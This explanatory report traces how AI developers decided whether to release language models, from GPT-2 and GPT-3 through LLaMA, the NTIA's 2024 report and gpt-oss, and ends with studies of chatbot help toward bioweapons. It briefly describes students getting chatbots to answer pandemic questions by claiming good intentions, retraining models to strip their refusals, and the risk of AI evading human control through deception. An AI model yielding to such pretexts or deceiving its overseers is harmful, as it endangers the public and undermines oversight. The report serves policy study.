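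Competition also affected the timing. In January 2019 Google researchers described a related system, Transformer-XL, and listed writing long, realistic articles among its exciting applications. Cameron expected Google to release its work in the ordinary way, and recalled thinking, "We should try and frame this." If Google had published a comparable model first, withholding GPT-2 would have achieved nothing, even as practice. OpenAI therefore had reason to go first if it wanted practice, but a company seeking attention would also want to go first, so the interviews do not rule out publicity as a motive.

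### Advanced AI behind the public ground

OpenAI's stated mission was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) safely. Its Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The announcement of GPT-2 did not mention AGI. Shevlane judged that OpenAI's background motives had more to do with AGI and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects), although the rules for releasing GPT-2 did not reflect this.

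In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that studies how to build superintelligent AI safely, decided to keep its research private by default because it did not want to accidentally speed up progress in AI capabilities. Concern about advanced AI was therefore already present in 2018 and 2019, while the public argument was about fake news and before companies started to cite it as a reason for restricting models.

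Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June 2019 that he would publish his own copy of GPT-2. In a call, OpenAI's Jack Clark described to him how people might misuse the model, using examples such as Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy took the harms more seriously after the call but still leaned towards publishing. A MIRI researcher later argued to him that restricting release would be practice for more dangerous models.

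The MIRI researcher then told Leahy that releasing GPT-2 would probably do little direct harm. The researcher was concerned instead with whether AI laboratories would feel free to take their time over far more powerful systems. OpenAI had taken a step towards a norm of caution, the researcher said, and Leahy could support or undermine it. Leahy changed his mind at once. He wanted researchers to be able to say that they were unsure about a model and needed time, without others mocking them.

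The practice argument persuaded Leahy after the disinformation argument had failed to. But he was only one person and already admired MIRI, so his case is limited evidence that the argument would persuade others. His decision not to release his model also had little effect on the supply of text generators, because the model turned out to be much worse than the full GPT-2.

### Why other laboratories held back

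Shevlane traced how other groups handled their own language models during and shortly after the GPT-2 release. Most withheld something, but few did so because they shared OpenAI's assessment of the danger.

| Group | Date | Largest model (parameters) | What it did | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | May 2019 | GPT-2 copy | Waited for OpenAI | Fairness to OpenAI, whose work it had used; expected a release soon |
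| University of Washington and Allen Institute (Grover) | May 2019 | About 1.5 billion | Withheld the largest generator until September, but sent it to researchers who asked | Did not want to antagonise colleagues who thought it dangerous |
| AI21 Labs | 2019 | Similar to GPT-2 | Followed OpenAI's schedule | Respect for colleagues, though it thought the risk of fake news overstated |
| NVIDIA | August 2019 | 8.3 billion | Published training code but not weights | Fear of bad publicity, according to Cameron |
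| Salesforce | September 2019 | 1.6 billion | Published the weights | Reproducible science and research on defences |
| Google | January 2020 | 2.6 billion | Withheld a chatbot's weights | Safety and bias |
| Microsoft | Early 2020 | 17 billion | Withheld weights | Risks of generated text, according to Cameron |

Google and Microsoft made their decisions after OpenAI had published the full GPT-2, so they were not merely waiting for OpenAI's release schedule to end. But Shevlane could not interview the teams responsible. The explanation for NVIDIA's and Microsoft's decisions comes from an OpenAI employee, who had an interest in believing that OpenAI's example had influenced other companies.

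Courtesy and fear of bad publicity can delay a release without leading a company to examine its own model. Hugging Face and AI21 learned to avoid overtaking OpenAI, but the argument that restriction is practice for more dangerous models depends on companies learning a broader habit of assessing a model's dangers before publishing it. Even groups that withheld their models sometimes released most of what others needed to build similar ones. One of the Brown University students who copied GPT-2 told Shevlane that a high-school student with NVIDIA's code and enough money could train a similar model.

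The number of groups that could build a model made any agreement to hold it back fragile. Suppose each group has a 90 per cent chance of holding it back, independently of the others. With five groups, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59 per cent. With twenty, it is 12 per cent. Bostrom and two colleagues called this kind of problem, in which the group least worried about a release decides for everyone, the unilateralist's curse. A norm that raised each group's chance to 99 per cent would raise the figure for twenty groups to 82 per cent. Practice could therefore be very valuable, but only if it influenced nearly every group.

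AI research is badly organised for that. Researchers from nearly 500 organisations had papers at ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, and 54 per cent of the papers had only academic authors. Companies can review their employees' papers before publication and block them, but university departments have little power to do so. In March 2019 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and charities, held a dinner for researchers and managers to discuss whether company reviews should include a check for malicious uses. They did not reach agreement, although one senior manager left wanting to look into the idea.

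Commercial incentives also worked against restraint, sometimes within a single company. While Google's researchers withheld their chatbot, a team in its cloud business gave free computing to Leahy and to the Brown students. One student told Shevlane that the team wanted research papers to show off Google's chips, and that it had asked the students to release their model quietly. The people who made the Grover and Salesforce models also thanked this team for its help.

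Salesforce defended its release by saying that it had consulted experts at the Partnership on AI, who drew on values "from across society". According to a member of the Partnership's staff, the experts had given Salesforce a list of questions to consider and had not recommended release. They had not consulted the Partnership's member organisations. Salesforce's researchers had learned that they should be able to show they had thought about risk, but the company kept its answers confidential, so nobody outside could check how well they had done so.

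### Whether a false alarm builds a norm

Cameron thought the controversy had changed companies' incentives. Ten years earlier, a company could present any new AI system as good news, but OpenAI had warned of the dangers loudly and long enough to make that harder. NVIDIA's conduct fits this account, if Cameron was right about its motives. A warning can therefore affect what companies do even if the model turns out to be harmless, because they fear the reaction to the next model.

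But the restriction also encouraged people to copy GPT-2. Leahy said OpenAI had made the model mysterious and frightening, which made replicating it "much cooler". The Grover team had asked for access to study GPT-2, and built its own model after OpenAI offered only limited use of a smaller version. The Brown students had also first wanted to study GPT-2 but could not get it. Shevlane directly connects OpenAI's failure to give researchers access with the copies that undercut its restriction.

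OpenAI's warning also annoyed many of the people whose norms it hoped to change. Some complained that journalists had tried the model before other scientists could. Others thought OpenAI was claiming credit for an advance by calling the model dangerous, since a model can hardly pose a new danger unless it can do something new. OpenAI reported an improvement from 18.3 to 17.48 on a standard test of predicting Wikipedia text, where lower scores are better. A researcher joked that this gain of 0.8 had made the technology dangerous. Another compared overstating AI's abilities to running up credit-card debt with the public's trust. These reactions suggest resentment, but they do not establish that researchers or the public took later warnings less seriously.

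A restriction probably does less damage to a developer's credibility if the developer says openly that it is practice. OpenAI called its decision an experiment but gave malicious use as the reason for it, and the press reported an emergency. It could have said that GPT-2 was probably harmless and that it wanted to practise. Fewer companies might then have feared bad publicity for ignoring the announcement. But Leahy held back after hearing almost exactly that argument for practice, and AI21 held back while saying that the danger was overstated, so such an announcement would still have persuaded some people.

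### The analogies with biology and computer security

OpenAI pointed to biotechnology and cybersecurity as fields that had long debated responsible publication. In both fields, scientists or officials have tried to limit what researchers published, but neither field offers a clear example of people learning restraint by practicing it on harmless work.

In biology, the US government created an advisory board on biosecurity after a 2004 report by the National Academy of Sciences on research and terrorism. In 2011 the board recommended against publishing two papers on how to make H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals, and the government agreed. The board later reversed its advice on revised versions, and journals published both papers in 2012. This gives some support for preparing early, because the board was in place seven years before the dispute. But the board was a government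 body with a defined task, while OpenAI was trying to create a habit among researchers who had no obligation to it.

Shevlane notes that scientists in the H5N1 case did not dispute that the virus was dangerous, and argued mainly about the risks and benefits of sharing the research. AI researchers in 2019, by contrast, disagreed about whether GPT-2 was dangerous at all, and about which product of their research posed the risk.

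A formative case for computer security came in 1988, when the Morris worm, a program written by a graduate student, caused widespread disruption across the early internet. Researchers at Berkeley recovered its code, and the Department of Defense reportedly encouraged them not to publish it. The department's research agency then paid for a centre to coordinate defences. That centre was created after the harm had occurred, whereas OpenAI was trying to establish institutions beforehand.

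Many security experts came to favour publishing software flaws, because publicity pushes manufacturers to repair them. That reasoning does not apply easily to text generators, because no manufacturer can issue a repair that stops people from believing a false story. Shevlane asked Rowan Zellers, who led the Grover project, whether releasing 1,000 machine guns together with 1,000 bulletproof vests would make the world safer. Zellers agreed that it would not, but thought researchers should be able to study the guns. Shevlane objected that studying a weapon does not always reveal a defence against it. Detectors for machine-written text were a partial defence, but somebody had to run them and readers had to care about the results.

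### Whether the practice carried over

OpenAI used staged release again in 2021 for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and found that people were using it to steer image generators, a use its staff had not thought much about. When OpenAI offered GPT-3 through hosted access, a member of its policy team described this as following up "unfinished business from GPT-2". OpenAI also delayed the GPT-3 paper by some months, partly because of concerns about AGI, and deliberately made it long and dull.

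OpenAI's staff had learned from GPT-2 how to control a model's weights, but some people who worried about advanced AI thought the GPT-3 paper was the greater danger, because it showed how much a developer could gain simply by training a larger model on more data. Keeping the weights private did nothing to stop rivals from learning this. Leahy, by then a full-time researcher, called OpenAI's demonstration potentially one of the most dangerous things anyone had ever done. Shevlane argues that developers tend to start with what they can control and then treat it as the source of risk. If he is right, people can get better at enforcing restrictions through practice without getting better at choosing what to restrict.

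There is weaker evidence that the norm spread through the industry. Copies of GPT-2 appeared within months, but by early 2022, about two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, nobody had published an open model equal to it. Shevlane attributes the difference mainly to the money and engineering needed to train GPT-3. Several large companies were keeping their language models private by then, often without saying why. GPT-2 may have made them more cautious, but they also had products to protect.

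The restrictions of 2026 came seven years after the experiment, somewhat later than the five years Cameron had allowed. Anthropic and OpenAI limited access to selected partners or customers, which was closer to OpenAI's 2019 research partnerships than to its staged release. But a company that found in testing that a model could attack software would have had reason to limit access even if OpenAI had published GPT-2 in full on the first day.

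## Keeping control after release: hosted access and open weights

In June 2020, OpenAI began to offer GPT-3, a model with over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, as a commercial product, and kept the weights. It justified this partly by arguing that a developer can undo a mistaken decision to host a model, but not a mistaken decision to publish its weights. A company that hosts a model can see what customers do with it, change how it behaves, and close an account or the whole service. It can do none of this to other people's copies once it has published the weights. By this reasoning, a developer that is unsure whether a model is dangerous should host it.

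This argument from reversibility has four premises:

1. Developers cannot foresee everything that people will do with a model.
2. A developer that hosts a model will notice serious harm soon after it starts.
3. The developer will then act, even if that costs it customers.
4. Nobody else will have published an equally good model in the meantime.

None of these premises is about a particular harm, so the argument has the same form whether the worry is spam, biological weapons or AI systems that escape control. This helps to explain why the argument lasted while the reasons for restriction changed. But it cannot justify a restriction by itself, because the power to withdraw a model is useful only if the developer might need to use it.

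Suppose, for illustration, that a hosted model benefits its users by $10 million a year, and that releasing its weights would raise this to $14 million because people could adapt them. The model might also make possible a crime costing $100 million a year. A developer hosting the model would notice the crime after three months and shut the model down. The developer's choice between hosting and open weights stops mattering once someone else publishes an equally good model.

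| Chance of harm | Time until an equal open model | Expected net benefit of publishing | Expected net benefit of hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | $20 million | $42.8 million |
| 10% | 1 year | $4 million | $6.8 million |
| 5% | 1 year | $9 million | $8.4 million |

Hosting a model is far better than publishing its weights when rivals are years behind, but publishing is better when the lead is shorter and harm is less likely. The argument that hosting is reversible includes no estimate of the lead or the chance of harm.

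### Why OpenAI hosted GPT-3

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for choosing an API over open weights. Selling access would pay for its research. Few small companies could run such large models, so hosting them would let more people use them. And OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily if it could still adjust access after release. Only the last is a reason to restrict anything. The harms OpenAI listed, including harassment, spam, radicalization and astroturfing (faking grassroots support), were similar to those it had feared from GPT-2. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) opened by contrasting OpenAI's earlier decision to withhold its text generator with its new plan to sell one.

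OpenAI started with a private test and reviewed each customer's application before it could launch. Reviewers asked who the end users were and how freely they could generate text, because a tool that writes unlimited text on any request is more useful to spammers than one that only summarises documents. They could also favour designs that limited the length of the output or had a person check it.

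Hosting gave OpenAI much better evidence of misuse than it had in 2019, when its staff had to search forums for people discussing GPT-2. In the best example, OpenAI (2024) reported working with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It pointed out that hackers who ran the models on their own hardware would never have had to deal with OpenAI. This supports the premise that a host can notice misuse and act on it, though the account is OpenAI's own. It does not show how much hacking the intervention prevented, because the hackers could turn to other tools.

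Restricting access also made some research harder. OpenAI set up a programme to give academics access, but tens of thousands applied, and OpenAI began with what it called a very limited number, giving priority to work on fairness and representation. Researchers who had other questions or needed the weights had to wait or find another model.

### Harms that nobody intends

OpenAI acknowledged in 2020 that GPT-3's text showed biases. Bias differs from spam because it can harm people even if nobody intends harm. If a company uses a model to sort job applications and the model ranks women lower, checking that the company is honest will not prevent this harm.

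By 2021 researchers had a long list of such problems. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, described 21 risks in six areas. Most of them worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The six areas were:

- discrimination, exclusion and toxic language
- leaks of private or sensitive information
- false or misleading information
- malicious use
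- harms from conversation, such as trusting a humanlike chatbot too much
- damage to jobs, the environment and equal access

Most of OpenAI's fears from 2019 fall under malicious use, where Weidinger and colleagues also put help with writing code for computer viruses and weapon systems. They excluded risks that depended on superintelligence or on capabilities several years away, so one cannot tell from the list whether DeepMind's researchers worried about those risks.

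Unintended harms give a developer a reason to host a model, because the developer can then correct a fault for every user at once, but they are a weaker reason to limit who may use it. Weidinger and colleagues recommended tracing each risk to its origin. For example, if a model reveals private details because they were in its training text, the developer can remove them from the text. They treated limits on access as one additional measure among many. Outsiders also have to find faults before the developer can correct them, and this is easier if they can study the model.

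### EleutherAI's case for publishing

Connor Leahy, who had decided not to publish his copy of GPT-2, co-founded EleutherAI in July 2020. It was a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. In a statement to the US Senate, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI said its founders had felt that withholding GPT-3 stifled research into the technology's abilities, limitations and biases.

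Leahy had held back GPT-2 because he feared more advanced AI. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model*, which InfoQ (2021) attributed to him, expressed the same fear and made three arguments for publishing.

EleutherAI's most original argument for releasing its models was that safety research needs large models. It argued that the first AI system powerful enough to transform society might be a scaled-up version of existing models, so researchers should study existing models while they are still safe. Some abilities appear only in large models, and interpretability (working out how a model's internal numbers produce its behaviour) requires access to the weights. GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, so EleutherAI was confident that other models of that size would not cause one either. It would not have released a vastly larger model, with a quadrillion parameters, because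 nobody could know what it might do.

EleutherAI also argued that withholding weights was futile. It claimed that more than 99 per cent of the damage from GPT-3 had happened when OpenAI published the paper, which showed that simply building a bigger model worked. OpenAI expected a lead of about six months at best over groups copying its work. EleutherAI thought a small number of well-funded groups would do almost all the harm, and those groups could train their own models.

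EleutherAI's last argument was that the scare over language models looked like "security theatre". It argued that a large company loses little by putting a model behind a commercial API and claiming to have contributed to safety, while cheap troll farms keep operating. It wanted people to study attacks on public discussion and develop countermeasures.

The research argument holds up best because it identifies a benefit that an ordinary API cannot provide and comes with a limit. The argument that withholding weights is futile was too strong for its time. EleutherAI wrote that if random volunteers could build a model like GPT-3, just about anyone could. But its largest model, published in early 2022, had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3. Several large companies had built models comparable to GPT-3 by 2021, which supports the claim about well-funded groups, but a criminal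 could not download most of them. The 99 per cent figures were guesses. If a particular harm mostly comes from people who could never train a model themselves, withholding the weights may prevent much of it.

### What OpenAI withheld about GPT-4

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld information as well as weights. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omitted the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, "given both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. OpenAI had published much of this information about GPT-3. A company cannot take back a published method any more than it can recall released weights, so the argument from reversibility applies to methods too. Withholding these details also addressed part of EleutherAI's objection that the GPT-3 paper had done more damage than publishing the weights would have.

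OpenAI's report cited both competition and safety as reasons for secrecy, but the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, gave competition more weight. Kahn (2023) reported in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’* that the secrecy was mainly meant to stop commercial rivals from quickly copying the model. In Vincent's article for The Verge, *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, Sutskever said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He expected that to change as models became able to cause a great deal of harm. He said "We were wrong" when asked why OpenAI had abandoned its early commitment to openness.

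By Sutskever's own account, the critics who said that safety was a cover for business were therefore partly right about GPT-4. The report's wording had given safety more prominence than he did. But he also volunteered the commercial motive, which he would be unlikely to do if he were using safety to hide it. Some observers suggested that OpenAI also withheld details of the training data because they could expose it to copyright claims. Sutskever answered that training data is technology and that OpenAI kept it private for the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the data.

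A company's conduct reveals more about its motives when safety and profit conflict than when the same decision serves both, as it did here. Independent experts could examine a model's training in confidence without revealing much to rivals, and OpenAI promised to share more details with third parties who could advise it on the trade-off. A company interested only in profit would have little reason to keep that promise.

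Companies can also have commercial reasons to publish a model's weights. OpenAI told the US government in 2024 that companies release open weights to build their brand, recruit staff and attract developers who improve their technology.

Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI objected to the secrecy itself. He told Vincent that people need to know what went into a model to judge where it will fail, and compared such a model to a self-driving car that has never trained in snow. Sutskever agreed that letting more people study the models had merit, and said OpenAI gave some academic institutions access for this purpose. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI's reasons were good but did not want individual companies to make such decisions. She wanted independent bodies to examine the risks.

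### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023, three weeks before GPT-4, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) explained that researchers without large computing budgets needed models they could study, partly to reduce bias, toxic comments and false statements. As a compromise, Meta would give the weights to approved researchers, case by case, under a licence that barred commercial use. Meta said the licence was meant "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

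The compromise lasted about a week. On 3 March, someone uploaded the weights to the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. *Runaway LLaMA* describes how users quickly put copies on other sites and Meta sent takedown requests. One programmer got the 13-billion-parameter version running on a MacBook Pro. In 2020 OpenAI had argued that hosting made large models available to people who couldn't run them, but by 2023 people could run some useful models themselves.

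Meta's approach gave it some control over who first received the weights, but no way to monitor or withdraw them afterwards. A licence restrains only people who fear the consequences of breaking it. The risk of a leak also grows with the number of recipients. If 1,000 researchers each had a one in a thousand chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be 63 per cent.

The leak also provided a test of whether open weights led to misuse. In March 2023, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute that slightly weaker models had been public for years, yet they knew of no documented malicious use of those models outside a research study. They knew of plenty of lazy or greedy uses, such as students cheating and a news site publishing financial advice full of errors, but people could do those things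 with a hosted model too. They proposed watching LLaMA for a few months and rethinking the risk if malicious uses were still conspicuously absent. They also warned against unsupported claims of misuse from companies with an interest in keeping models proprietary.

Three months later, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023). They were concerned about spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment. They accepted that open models help researchers find flaws and that they keep a few companies from dominating the market, but argued that, for now, developers could update and control centralised models more effectively. They asked what risk assessment Meta had done and whether it had considered an API.

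The senators reported one comparison, in which ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone pretending to be a person's son and needing money, and LLaMA wrote it. This shows that LLaMA lacked a safeguard, but a fraudster can write such a note without help. The letter's examples of actual LLaMA use were people automating conversations on the dating app Tinder and a Stanford chatbot that its makers took offline after it gave false and troubling answers. Its examples of malware, phishing and financial fraud involved ChatGPT, a hosted model. The senators wrote that fraudulent use of LLaMA was "easy to imagine".

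By Narayanan and Kapoor's test, this was some evidence that they were right. But the test was biased towards finding no misuse of open weights. OpenAI can find criminals in its logs, while nobody keeps logs for copies of LLaMA on private computers, and a victim of fraud can't tell which model wrote an email. A lack of reports is therefore weaker evidence that a model isn't being misused when its weights are open than when it is hosted.

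Meta said after the leak that it would continue its open research, according to Fortune (2023). Despite the leak and the letter, it published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, in July 2023.

### Concentrated power against irreversible release

Jeremy Howard had been unable to decide in 2019 whether OpenAI should publish GPT-2. By July 2023 he was firmly against restriction. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, was responding to proposals to license the development of the most capable models. His argument starts from the assumption that AI may become extremely powerful:

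1. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never cause harm, just as nobody can guarantee it of a computer.
2. A government that demands such a guarantee will therefore push developers to keep the model itself private and offer the public a narrow service.
3. People with the full model can retrain it and use it to build better ones, so they will become far more powerful than people limited to the service.
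4. Others will then try to steal the model, train their own or take over the organisations that control it.
5. The most powerful technology in the world ends up with those who are rich enough to build it or ruthless enough to steal it.

Howard preferred that governments regulate how people use AI. They could hold users liable for harm, protect sensitive facilities such as chemical laboratories, and require people to disclose when they connect AI to these facilities. He thought most people would use open models to create and protect, and that relying on these people was safer than depending on a few companies.

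This objection is stronger than the claim that open models are harmless, because it accepts that powerful models are dangerous. As models become more powerful, both misuse and monopoly control of them become more serious. But Howard's alternative depends on catching the people who misuse models and on courts being able to compensate for the harm. Liability would do little to stop someone who wants to kill thousands of people and expects to die too. And if weights are stolen as easily as he predicted, restricting release won't contain the danger, but it won't keep power concentrated for long either.

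Two months later, Seger and colleagues made the fullest case for keeping some models closed. They agreed that open-source software had done much good and that publishing AI models had so far been beneficial overall. But they were concerned about models "likely to be developed in the near future" that might help people build biological or chemical weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They conceded that existing models were arguably not yet capable enough to enable the most extreme harms.

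Seger and colleagues expected open release to favour attackers more with AI than with ordinary software. Publishing a program's code often helps defenders, because anyone can find a flaw and the developer can send out a repair. Research into an AI model's flaws is slow and expensive, and the solution is often unclear. Even when a developer has a fix, it can't make people install it, and malicious users have reason to keep the old version. Anyone with the weights can also retrain a model to remove its safeguards. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security put the typical cost of this at a few hundred dollars (CNAS, 2023).

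Seger and colleagues wrote that these models could become safe to publish once society was better able to resist their misuse. Until then, they wanted developers to give researchers and auditors deeper access than ordinary customers have, and to involve more people in decisions about AI. Deeper access could answer much of EleutherAI's research argument, but only if companies provide it on a useful scale. OpenAI's experience with tens of thousands of academic applicants suggests that this is hard. Deeper access answers Howard's argument less well, because the company still chooses who gets it.

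The case also depended on a forecast of harms. In 2019 OpenAI could show reporters the fake news it feared. In 2023 Seger and colleagues applied the argument from reversibility to far more serious harms, which they said models probably could not yet cause. More serious harms justify more caution at a given probability, but nobody had a good estimate of that probability.

### The executive order and the NTIA's finding

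On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of powerful models to report to the US government. It applied to "dual-use foundation models". Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023) gives most of the definition: a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. A model also counted if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. As Scharre explained, the order gave three examples of the risk:

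- making it much easier for non-experts to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws
- evading human control through deception

The examples did not include disinformation, OpenAI's chief worry in 2019, or the spam, fraud and harassment that the senators had complained about in June. The definition was not limited to these examples, and elsewhere the order promoted labels to identify machine-made images and text. The government still worried about fake content, but no longer used it as a criterion for deciding which models to watch most closely.

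The size requirement was a poor match for the danger of open weights. LLaMA's two largest versions met it, but the 13-billion-parameter version, which ran on a laptop, probably did not.

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) told the Commerce Department to study the publication of model weights but did not forbid it. The job went to one of the department's agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). In its submission to the NTIA, OpenAI argued that hosted models and open weights both had a place. It recommended that developers of very expensive models test for catastrophic risks before any kind of release. Before publishing weights, they should also test versions modified as a malicious user might modify them.

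In its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (30 July 2024), the NTIA used the marginal-risk approach and advised the government not to restrict open weights. According to FedScoop, the agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It wanted the government to monitor open models and keep the option of restricting them later. According to the Benton Institute's summary of the same title, this monitoring would include measuring how long open models take to match the best closed ones.

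Seger and colleagues could object that waiting for evidence suits a harm that starts small, such as spam, better than one whose first case could kill thousands. If the government waits for proof that a published model is dangerous, the proof may come too late for anyone to recall the weights. The NTIA's monitoring can help only if tests reveal a dangerous ability before publication. But restricting open weights without waiting for evidence would certainly have hurt researchers and small companies, in order to guard against an ability that no tester had yet demonstrated.

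President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The revocation also removed the federal definition of a dual-use model. The NTIA's recommendation against restrictions had never been binding, and it was broadly consistent with the new administration's early policy.

### Open weights since 2025

In 2023 Sutskever predicted that within a few years it would be obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI was unwise. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model that competed with OpenAI's best. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said his company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, according to Fortune (2025). Naveen Rao of the data company Databricks gave Fortune a commercial explanation for OpenAI's new plan to publish weights. He said that value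 was moving from the models to the products built with them, and that open weights would let OpenAI reach customers who did not want to use ChatGPT or its API.

OpenAI still took the argument from reversibility seriously. In July 2025 Altman postponed the release for more safety tests, because the company could not take the weights back once they were published. That August it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI described the main test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They acted as a well-equipped attacker and retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it. For biology, they trained it on relevant tasks and let it search the web. For hacking, they trained it on competition problems that involve breaking into computer systems.

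The retrained model still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" threshold in both areas. It was only slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models. OpenAI had recommended this kind of test to the NTIA. The test can't rule out that an outsider will later find a better way to retrain the model, which OpenAI could not then withdraw.

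Because the comparison is with other open models, each new release also makes the next one easier to justify. By 2026 many of those releases came from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Z.AI. An American company that withholds a model no better than the Chinese ones does little to limit what people can do, because they can use the Chinese models instead.

Meta, once the most prominent American advocate of open weights, now decides case by case whether to release them. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. In April 2026 the company launched Muse Spark as a closed model, and in August it published the weights of a different model, Muse Glimmer. Safety and competition are again both reasons to withhold weights, since a company that hopes to lead has more to lose by giving away its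 best model.

The delay gained from a closed release depends on the lag that the NTIA wanted to measure, and estimates of that lag differ. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI put the average at about three months on its index of general capability, while *Open Technical Problems* (2026) gives 6 to 12 months. The lag may differ for a particular dangerous skill, such as hacking. OpenAI told the NTIA that today's most advanced capabilities would eventually spread widely, and proposed using the time before then to strengthen defences, for example by giving operators of critical infrastructure early access.

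Whether the lag is three months or a year matters a great deal to the argument from reversibility. In the invented example at the start of this section, with a 10 per cent chance of harm, hosting is clearly better than publishing if the lag is a year and only just better if it is six months. At three months hosting is worse, because equally good open weights are released just as the developer notices the harm and shuts down its own model.

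## Help with biological and chemical weapons

Seger and colleagues list help with biological and chemical weapons among the harms that could make a future model too dangerous to publish. This risk differs from disinformation, which many people spread and where each false story does little damage. OpenAI's staff could therefore search forums in 2019 and expect to find some misuse if the danger was real. Very few people try to make biological weapons, and most of them fail. But a virus that spreads from person to person could kill millions, so even a small increase in the chance of one successful attack could outweigh large benefits from publishing a model.

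The essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that publishing the weights of a model able to help amateurs significantly would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation. The estimate is based on such models adding "somewhat more than 0.1%" to the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed about 30 million people. An increase of exactly 0.1% would give 30,000 deaths a year, so the larger figure requires an increase of about 0.33% or a deadlier pandemic. The essay calls the estimate quite uncertain because it depends on how many slightly competent bioterrorists there are.

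A lack of attacks is very weak evidence of safety when the yearly risk is this small. If published models added a third of one per cent to the yearly chance of a pandemic, there would still be a 97 per cent chance of ten years passing without an additional pandemic. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from experiments on what models help people to do.

AI companies usually group chemical weapons with biological ones, but the argument for restricting release is weaker for chemical weapons because they don't spread from person to person. The main published experiments have been on biology.

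### Whether knowledge is the bottleneck

A case for restricting a model on this ground needs four premises:

1. Some people want to cause mass death with such weapons, and would try if they thought they could succeed.
2. What stops them is mainly a lack of knowledge, and not a lack of materials, equipment or laboratory skill.
3. A model supplies that knowledge better than search engines, textbooks and university courses do.
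4. Restricting the model keeps the knowledge from them.

The second premise is the most disputed. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), the researcher Jonas Sandbrink supported it with the case of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons. Its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology but may have misunderstood a basic fact about the agent he was working on, which a chatbot could have explained. Sandbrink offered this as only one possible reason for the failure. He also left open whether people could learn such subjects any better from the models of 2023 than from a search engine.

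If the main obstacle to making these weapons is physical, a model that explains the science better makes little difference. States try to prevent nuclear terrorism by controlling uranium, not physics textbooks. Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, or skill that is hard to put into words, such as how to handle an instrument or recognise that a sample is going bad. A model that can supply every relevant fact could still be poor at teaching such skills.

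### How biology entered the release debate

In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (June 2023), Soice, Rocha and colleagues described an exercise from a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Three groups of three or four people without scientific training had an hour to learn from GPT-4 and other chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate viruses and outlined how a person might obtain them. They occasionally refused, but often answered once a student claimed to have good intentions.

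Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots could not yet help a non-expert cause a pandemic, mainly because scientists had not publicly identified a virus that was both accessible and likely to cause one. They wanted outside experts to test every model larger than GPT-3 before its public release. They also wanted developers to leave the riskiest virology papers out of the training data, and DNA manufacturers to screen their orders. Screening would be useful even if models did not add to the danger, because it would also stop some attackers who had never used a chatbot.

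By their own description, this was a qualitative classroom exercise and not a rigorous experiment. No group attempted the same task without chatbots.

That October, a team that included several of the same researchers studied open weights in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023). The team asked 17 people, ranging from non-experts to biology graduate students, to pose as bioterrorists seeking a historical pandemic virus, and chose one that was unlikely to cause another pandemic. The participants questioned both the official version of Meta's Llama 2 and a version that developers had retrained to stop refusing requests.

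The participants had to say openly that they wanted to kill people. The official model almost always refused such requests, so it could represent a future hosted model with reliable safeguards. The retrained version could represent that future model after someone had downloaded its weights and removed the safeguards. Nobody obtained all the necessary information in the one to three hours allowed, although one person came very close. The researchers then found that the retrained model would supply each missing piece if they asked the right question.

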